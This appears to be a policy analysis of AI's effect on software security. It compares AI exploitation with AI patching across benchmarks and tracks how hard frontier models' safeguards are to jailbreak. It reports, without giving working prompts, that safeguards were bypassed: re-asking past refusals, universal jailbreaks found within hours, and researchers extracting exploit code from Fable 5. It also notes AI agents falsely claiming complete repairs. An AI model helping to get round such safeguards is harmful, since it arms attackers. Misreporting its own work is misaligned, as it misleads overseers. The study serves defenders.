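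The estimate of no change in the number of exploited flaws is imprecise. For flaws exploited within three months, the 95% interval implied by Mosk's estimate runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. The fall in the share of flaws that were exploited is also uncertain. Compared with the Chinese firms, it is significant over one month but not over three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant over three months but not over one. Only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities in the main period had evidence of exploitation within three months. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

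Most of the fall was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using on the day of disclosure. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. A fall in zero-days would be especially valuable, and would be expected if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

However, the number of zero-days did not change either, and their share would have fallen even if the defenders had pre-empted none. Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code is by definition found another way. Adding thousands of scanned flaws to the total therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. The test also came early, since attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days of April to September before the launch. With only about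 four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect.

Attackers did not visibly take advantage of the extra disclosures, which fits the earlier evidence that a shortage of flaws was not holding them back. They did have more to work with, since public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a public forecasting system rated the new flaws as dangerous as the old ones.

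### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers got no access through Glasswing, but a similar model soon became available to them. Within a month, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

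Hosted models like these still have safeguards that may stop an attacker, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal. Attackers could also afford to use these models. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

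AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders, and several groups have estimated it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June. Lbath and colleagues cite CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and made their own from twelve security benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate for hacking, and Epoch AI has a separate estimate for general ability.

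| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 and the best US models, on hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

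Lbath and colleagues also dated the first documented uses on real software. Open-weight systems found flaws without human help about 10 months after the first system of any kind did, and with an expert's accuracy after nearly 14 months. These are upper bounds, because a model can have an ability before anyone documents it.

These averages don't predict how long a particular head start will last. AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months came from models up to February 2026 and might not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview made. Open-weight models progressed unevenly that summer. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher than any previous open-weight model but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

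Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In a comparison by Anthropic, cited by Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If both models had 410 attempts, that is about 49 successes against 57, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic had an interest in showing both that dangerous abilities spread and that its own model was better, so it is hard to say which model any bias would favor.

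One such comparison does not show that the two models are equal at everything. By August, defenders with access to the newer Mythos 5 again had a better model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write browser exploits. In another test, which had a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could do roughly what the Glasswing partners could do in April. Whether that helps them depends on how many of the flaws from April are still unpatched.

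### Adding up the defenders' time

Two delays from the earlier sections allow a rough comparison. Vendors took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix, and organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes for flaws known to be under attack.

96 + 43 = 139 days, or about 4.6 months

119 + 43 = 162 days, or about 5.3 months

That is longer than a head start of 4 months and shorter than one of 6 to 8. The GLM-5.3 case falls in between, and different defenders had different amounts of time before its weights were due on 28 August:

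| Defender | First access | Days until 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April, or several weeks earlier for many of them | 143 or more |
| IBM | 19 May | 101 |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 87 |

A launch partner working at the typical pace would have had just enough time to fix a flaw it found on the first day. The organisations that joined in June had little more than half the time they would have needed. Most software companies were in neither group.

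Adding the two medians gives only a rough estimate of the median total delay. Suppose three flaws take 90, 100 and 200 days to fix, and their fixes take 200, 40 and 30 days to install. The medians are 100 and 40, which sum to 140, but the total delays are 290, 140 and 230 days, so their median is 230. Security delays are so uneven that the true median is probably above the sum. If the two delays followed independent exponential distributions with medians of 108 and 43 days, the median total would be about 175 days. The real figure is likely to be lower than 175 because fix times cluster around disclosure deadlines.

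The calculation also starts when the vendor gets the report, so it leaves out the time needed to run the model, check its findings and write them up. By May, Anthropic's scan had produced thousands of severe candidate vulnerabilities that nobody had yet checked. Adding 30 days for these steps would bring the total to between 169 and 192 days.

Far more important, the medians leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, and no plausible head start is long enough if a flaw is never fixed. Seven months after the launch, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unfixed.

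Chrome's developers took 16 to 26 days to fix the flaws that AI systems reported. With another 43 days for installation, the total is about two months, much shorter than every estimate of the defenders' head start. Attackers also need time after a model comes out to find flaws, build exploits and choose victims. A head start of four or five months therefore seems long enough for software with a well-funded owner and prompt updates, but it is too short for much other software.

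When it announced the June expansion, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches, which are the right steps to speed up.

### Slowing the frontier instead

Delaying new capabilities would also give defenders more time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

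*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses a model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about 5 to 7% of the delay, and 1 to 3% of a head start of four to eight months. The model depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research proceeds, but an effect much smaller than the delay is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate does not cover a delay that all the leading developers agreed to.

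Even a longer delay would not necessarily lengthen the defenders' head start. Suppose a closed model would be ready for selected defenders in January and an open-weight model would match it in July. If the closed model is delayed until March and the open-weight developer keeps to its schedule, the defenders' lead shrinks from six months to four. The defenders would gain two more months to clear the backlog of vulnerabilities found by earlier models before the new model finds more, which may help an overloaded maintainer more than a better search tool would. The lead grows only if the delay also slows the developers who follow, or if a company withholds a finished model from the public while defenders use it.

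Anthropic's pause on general release could have that second effect if defenders get access in the meantime, but it cannot hold back open-weight models from other companies. Organisations that cut their installation time from 43 days to 36 would gain a week on every flaw, more than twice the estimated effect of the training delay.

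## Experiments that set AI attack against AI repair

In a controlled experiment, researchers can give the same AI model the same flaw twice, once to exploit and once to repair, with the same limits on time and money. They can then compare how well it does at each task. Records of real software, such as those from Project Glasswing, don't allow this comparison, and they leave out failed attempts and the effort each side put in.

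### Early results

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid finders between $10 and $30,485. An AI agent got a description of each flaw and up to three attempts to exploit or patch it.

| Agent | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
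| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents that the researchers built | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

The commercial coding tools in the first three rows were much better at repair than at attack. The software around the model mattered a lot, since o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI but at most 60% when run in the researchers' own agent.

The two columns cover the same flaws, but the test for patches was too lenient. A patch only had to stop one known exploit and keep the system's own tests passing. The agents also knew which flaw to fix. When they had to find one themselves, the best agent succeeded 12.5% of the time.

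Other tests cover newer models, and some of their results favour attack. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and patching flaws. OpenAI notes that an attacking agent has a clear goal and keeps going until it drains the funds, while an auditing agent sometimes stops after finding one problem.

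The definition of a successful defence can also change the result. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran 23 contests with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. The agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team entries and broke into the opponent's system in 28.3%. Defence's apparent lead did not hold when defenders also had to keep their services running and stop every attack.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

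In the most direct comparison so far, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested three AI systems on 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws. The systems received the same crash reports for attack and repair. An attack passed if it triggered the flaw with visible effects, and a repair passed if the patched program built correctly and those effects disappeared.

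| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |

The two OpenAI models ran in the same software, so comparing them is a small test of whether attack and repair improve together. GPT-5.3-Codex failed at 48 attacks and 34 repairs, while the newer GPT-5.5 failed at 8 attacks and 31 repairs. The shift towards attack is 17.7 percentage points (95% interval 9.3 to 26.0), which is too large to put down to chance. But it comes from a single pair of models, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a specialised coding model, which may have helped it with repairs.

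A model may have seen the fix or a working exploit for a public flaw during training, in which case a good score partly reflects memory. Heldt and colleagues therefore built five further environments around nonpublic problems. Four involve flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth is a protocol variant they constructed. Seven systems attempted attack and repair, and graders awarded partial credit between 0 and 1.

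| Environment | Mean attack score | Mean repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair. Four of the seven systems averaged more than 0.5 at attack, but none scored above 0.32 at repair.

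A score of 0.5 for an attack does not represent the same skill as 0.5 for a repair, so the size of these gaps means little. The researchers also chose software they knew well, not a random sample. In two further environments based on cryptography, repair scored higher than attack. Results also varied by type of flaw among the public flaws. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already freed, and repaired 11 of them.

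Pointing agents to the relevant part of the code raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five nonpublic environments and made no difference in the other two, C and D0. Agents that could not repair the flaws in those two apparently needed more than the location of the relevant code.

### When the attacker can respond

Heldt and colleagues also let attackers and defenders take turns, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker could read the defender's patch before trying again, as a real attacker often can with open-source software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code.

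The defenders did badly, but this result is much weaker evidence than 117 independent trials would be. Each round continued the same agents' sessions and started from the software as the previous round had left it. A defender that misunderstands a flaw at the start and keeps working from that misunderstanding can lose ten rounds because of one mistake. The attacker also keeps what it has learned. If the rounds were independent, the 95% range for the attacker's share of wins would be about 94% to almost 100%. The true uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated from the totals.

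The attacker could also "win" without a successful attack, because the defender lost if its patch failed to build or broke the program's normal functions. Twenty-five of the rounds took place in environments C and D0, where no system had managed any repair even without an opponent. Environment A is more informative, because single repairs there had earned half the available credit on average, yet the defender won only 2 of 49 rounds.

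The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what happened to the patch. In one, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and got around it. The 115 wins don't show how often this happens.

Heldt and colleagues separately looked at 524 intervals in which the defender's code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). Some intervals cover unfinished work and many come from the same sessions, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. But the result does show that stopping one exploit is a poor test of a repair.

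### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A larger experiment tested finding and repair together. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final in 2025, seven teams' systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

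| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The share of flaws patched grew 2.7-fold and the share found grew 2.3-fold, so repair at least kept up with discovery. Part of the gain came from changes to the contest. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the semifinal a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had triggered itself. The final dropped that requirement and let teams run their systems on their own cloud computers.

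Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find, since ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 under good conditions. The winning system gained much of its lead by running reliably while close competitors stopped working partway through.

The systems found real flaws too. DARPA announced 18 real flaws and 11 patches, while the later analysis counted 25 flaws, 12 of them with patches. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws in widely used software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

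DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the cost per success, not per repaired flaw. A success could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure overstates the cost of repair, since the money also paid for searching for flaws and for seven teams' duplicated work.

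The contest did not measure how well systems could attack software. To prove a flaw, a system only had to make the program misbehave, for example by crashing it. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, which is stricter than testing it against a single exploit. However, no team tried to defeat another team's patch.

### How often AI-written patches are correct

Running an attack shows whether it works. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no equally direct test for a repair. Suppose Larkzip reads file names in two places and doesn't check their length in either. A patch that adds the check in one place stops the reported exploit and passes all the volunteers' tests, but an attacker can still use the other place. A patch that refuses every file with a long name would stop the attack completely but also reject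 legitimate files.

To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the contest's 63 planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, to two simple patching agents that both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two reviewers then manually checked the patches that passed the automatic tests.

| Agent | Flaws patched according to the tests | Flaws patched according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
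| Claude Code | 53 (84%) | 33 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval, a specialised patching agent | 57 (90%) | 31 (49%) |

Some patches treated only the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges. Patch accuracy varied widely among the finalists' own systems. The winner's patches were correct 84% of the time and one rival's 100%, while two other teams managed only 32% and 23%, largely because of bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges.

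These error rates cast doubt on the early lead for repair. In BountyBench, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5%. If only 33 in 53 of those patches were correct, its repair score would drop to about 54%, slightly below its attack score. The 33-in-53 rate comes from different flaws and tests, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes FLAWED, a study of harder cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch six real flaws, each needing changes in several parts of the code. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, a co-author of the study, says the team chose severe flaws less than two months old because models may have memorised the fixes for older ones. The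 team also threw out 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the official fix.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The team had expected a success rate above 67%. The rate of clean fixes was 31% when all the guidance in the instructions was correct and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the remedy. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw only blocked the known route to the dangerous code and left that code in place, so another route might still reach it.

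Six flaws are too few to give a general rate, and results varied widely between them. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have made the models perform worse. Still, the study gives reason for caution about using AI to repair difficult flaws. The failure rate was much higher than the 7% of security fixes that Li and Paxson found to be incomplete in 2017, although projects had already accepted those fixes, while the models' fixes were first drafts.

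Newer models do better on CWE-bench, from November 2026. It has 250 tasks based on real open-source projects, with new flaws inserted. The agent is told what kind of attacks the software faces, but not what the flaws are, where they are, or how many places they affect. It has an hour to find and fix them all, and hidden tests check both security and normal functions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of the time on a single attempt and passed 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, passed 42%.

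The higher scores probably reflect both better models and easier flaws. People reviewed these tests so that incomplete repairs would fail, which makes the 67% more credible than an ordinary test score. The 79% is harder to use in practice, because a maintainer with four patches, one of which works, has to identify it without the benchmark's hidden tests.

Agents are not reliable judges of their own work either. In Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the scored cases, but 9 of those repairs received less than full credit.

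Checking patches costs more than generating them. An attempt in the FLAWED study cost $2.11 or $2.81 depending on the model, so at a 26% success rate, a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. Zhang, Park and colleagues paid $341 in total for their two agents' work, then spent two person-weeks checking the patches.

### From a public fix to an exploit

Even a correct patch can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could use that information. In June 2026 the researchers gave the models recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows, without internet access. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. The first Firefox exploit took under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost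 about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

For an organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix, the median for flaws known to be under attack, the change is large:

| Time to write an exploit | Days exposed before installation |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 |
| 1 day | 42 |

A fairly slow organisation avoided most of the danger when exploits took a month, but if they take a day, almost every day it delays an update adds to its exposure. Updating within a week would cut that exposure from 42 days to 6.

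Users cannot avoid some of the delay. Firefox is open source, and the fixes in the experiment were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Attackers could study the fixes during that time, before users could install them. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly, which cuts the average wait from about 15 days to between 3 and 4 if fixes arrive at an even rate. Publishing each fix and its release together would eliminate this wait, but that is harder for a project whose developers work in public.

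The ability has already spread beyond Anthropic. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model nobody can withdraw or switch off, had turned public but unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases.

The measurement covers only one step of an attack. The Firefox tests used the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, without the rest of the browser and its other protections. A criminal would also have to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid being noticed. These extra steps may be one reason Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the observed time to attack.

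### What happens outside the test

Besides patching software, real defenders such as hospitals can monitor their networks, limit what each machine can reach and keep backups. An exploit that works in 96% of tests might have to get past three such barriers. If each independently stopped half of the attacks, only 12% would succeed. Most of these experiments, like AISI's hacking tests, include no such barriers.

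Repair scores don't measure whether patches get installed. In Lohn and Jackson's model, installation mattered more than how fast vendors write patches. It can also matter more than patch quality. If AI writes correct patches for 85% of flaws and half of machines have them after a month, about 43% of exposures are closed. Correct patches for every flaw would raise that to 50%, while installing the existing patches on 80% of machines would raise it to 68%.

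The tests can also make attackers look weaker than they are. Researchers assign each agent a particular flaw, but a criminal can pick the easiest one. An agent with a 10% chance of exploiting any given flaw has a 99% chance of exploiting at least one out of 50, if the attempts are independent.

AI agents in these experiments attack because researchers instruct them to, so the results don't show whether real attackers would bother. Criminals choose targets that pay and often have easier ways in, such as stolen passwords. In VulnCheck's records, attackers have used hardly any of the flaws that people found with AI help, although models could probably have written exploits for many more.

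## Tests of AI safeguards from one model generation to the next

Criminals who want a leading hosted model to write exploits for them must first get past its safeguards. Nobody keeps a public catalogue of jailbreaks like the CVE list, and developers rarely publish when they learned of a jailbreak and when they fixed it. AI safety's closest equivalent to lifecycle data is a handful of tests in which experts recorded how long they took to defeat a model's safeguards, and one well-documented incident.

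### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's testers pose as attackers and search for universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares their results for two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the older system. Jailbreaking the newer system took over 7 hours of expert work, and the testers had to develop a new jailbreak.

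AISI puts the increase in effort at about 40-fold, which gives

doubling time = 6 months × ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 1.1 months

AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete (their time horizon) doubled every 4.7 to 8 months. At those rates, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in six months, while the effort needed to defeat the safeguards grew by a factor of 40. On these figures, safeguards improved much faster than capabilities.

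The comparison is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two systems. The rise could simply reflect a difference between two products, which may even come from different developers. Part of the rise also came from blocking public jailbreaks. While a public jailbreak still works, an attacker only needs the time to look it up. Once the developer has blocked the public ones, the attacker has to invent a new one, which takes hours. Blocking the next batch of public jailbreaks won't multiply the effort by 40 again.

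The two doubling times also describe different domains. One is for hacking time horizons, and the other is for biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended domains. The same model's safeguards can be much weaker elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker says jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

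A safeguard that takes 7 hours to jailbreak is still only a small obstacle to a determined expert. If expert time costs $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that a model's compliance is not the same as risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

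### The tests of 2026

If the effort had kept doubling every 1.1 months, a system released six months after the second one would have taken about 280 hours to jailbreak. The 2026 results are far below that.

In April, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to OpenAI. It worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

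For Claude Fable 5, released in June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The paper cites Anthropic's documentation of the model and does not specify the domain or whether the jailbreak was universal. It was probably not universal, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

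AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours.

| System | Domain | Expert effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system in AISI's comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Newer system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Yes |
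| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not specified | Hours for single exchanges, days for longer tasks | Not specified |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours | Yes |

The domain changes partway down this table, so the table doesn't show that progress stopped at about seven hours. If hacking was among the categories that used to take 10 minutes, six hours would be a 36-fold improvement. If the best safeguards against hacking already took hours to defeat in 2025, there may have been no improvement at all. Only a series of tests in one domain could show which is true.

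The two OpenAI models are the closest thing to such a series. If the effort required had doubled every 1.1 months, it would have risen from six hours in April to nearly 30 in July. AISI still often needed only hours, but it had far more access to GPT-5.6 than a real attacker would. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts while they experiment. The July result is therefore a poor estimate of the effort a criminal would need, but testing with this much access is a good way to find weaknesses before criminals do.

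Attackers' methods improve as well. CNAS reports that a defence Anthropic tested in January 2026 withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, and that AISI developed a stronger attack method the following month. The hours needed to defeat a safeguard can therefore fall even if the safeguard stays the same. The human times used to calculate time horizons are less affected, since they measure how long experts take to complete a fixed set of tasks.

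OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, as one would expect if jailbreaks are plentiful in the same sense as software flaws. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the model used normally. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This improved protection against that attack, but stopping one known attack is a weak test of a safeguard, as it is of a software patch.

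### Better models are not automatically safer

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though their better understanding of requests might be expected to help. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Ren and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of −31.4% between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the square of which is also about 0.10.

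An R² this low means that robustness does not rise just because models get smarter, which makes it a better measure of safety work than many safety benchmarks. It also means that developers cannot count on the next model to fix the problem.

AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing them. The model that took 5 hours to jailbreak in one domain and 10 minutes in others is good evidence for this, because its general capability was the same in both tests. Effort may not be the whole explanation, because AISI also notes that a developer can block more requests in domains with few legitimate uses, such as work with dangerous viruses, than in domains like finding software flaws, which defenders need to do every day.

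GPT-5.6's monitoring system shows a similar gap. On difficult test cases, it caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking ones, so its miss rate was nearly four times as high for hacking. The two sets of cases may not be equally difficult.

Newer models can also do worse than older ones. OpenAI scores how well its models follow its policy on hacking in challenging conversations drawn from real use, where 1 is a perfect score:

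| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.981 |

The shortfall from a perfect score doubled from 0.036 in GPT-5.4 to 0.072 in GPT-5.5, then fell to 0.019 in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Whether safeguards appear to be improving or declining therefore depends on which models are compared. These scores cover the models' own behaviour, without the filters around them.

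### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which makes different developers easier to compare. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or hacking threats. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, using an automated toolkit that ran several hundred thousand prompts based on known types of attack. The spending estimates assume an attacker with the same toolkit.

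| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The costs of Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models differ by a factor of at least 240. All four models were available in the same month, so the spread between developers is at least six times the 40-fold rise that AISI measured between two systems. An industry average would hide these differences between developers.

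FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with AISI's because the two tests measured different things. AISI's experts could invent new attacks and adjust them using information that outsiders lack, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques. At $200 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of expert work, many times what AISI often needed. The leaderboard is therefore a better guide to how hard the safeguards are to break for a low-effort attacker than for an expert. FAR.AI makes the same point, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

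Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if all four models were equally good at hacking, an attacker would pay $24 for a universal hacking jailbreak. Raising the price for Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 would not change that cost. Bringing Grok 4.5's safeguards up to the level of the best two models would help a great deal, and FAR.AI considers this achievable because every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. It also reports that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

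In practice the models are not equally capable, so strong safeguards on the most capable one still protect abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse while defenders prepare, even if they can't prevent all of it. By the defence-first measure, a new model's safeguards need to hold until a weakly defended model catches up. Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind, and their safeguards are easy to remove. The new model's safeguards therefore need to hold for months, but AISI's experts have often broken safeguards within hours.

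### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published enough dates about Fable 5, mainly in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to reconstruct a timeline similar to the life cycle of a software vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
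| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new filter for Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it blocked everyone.

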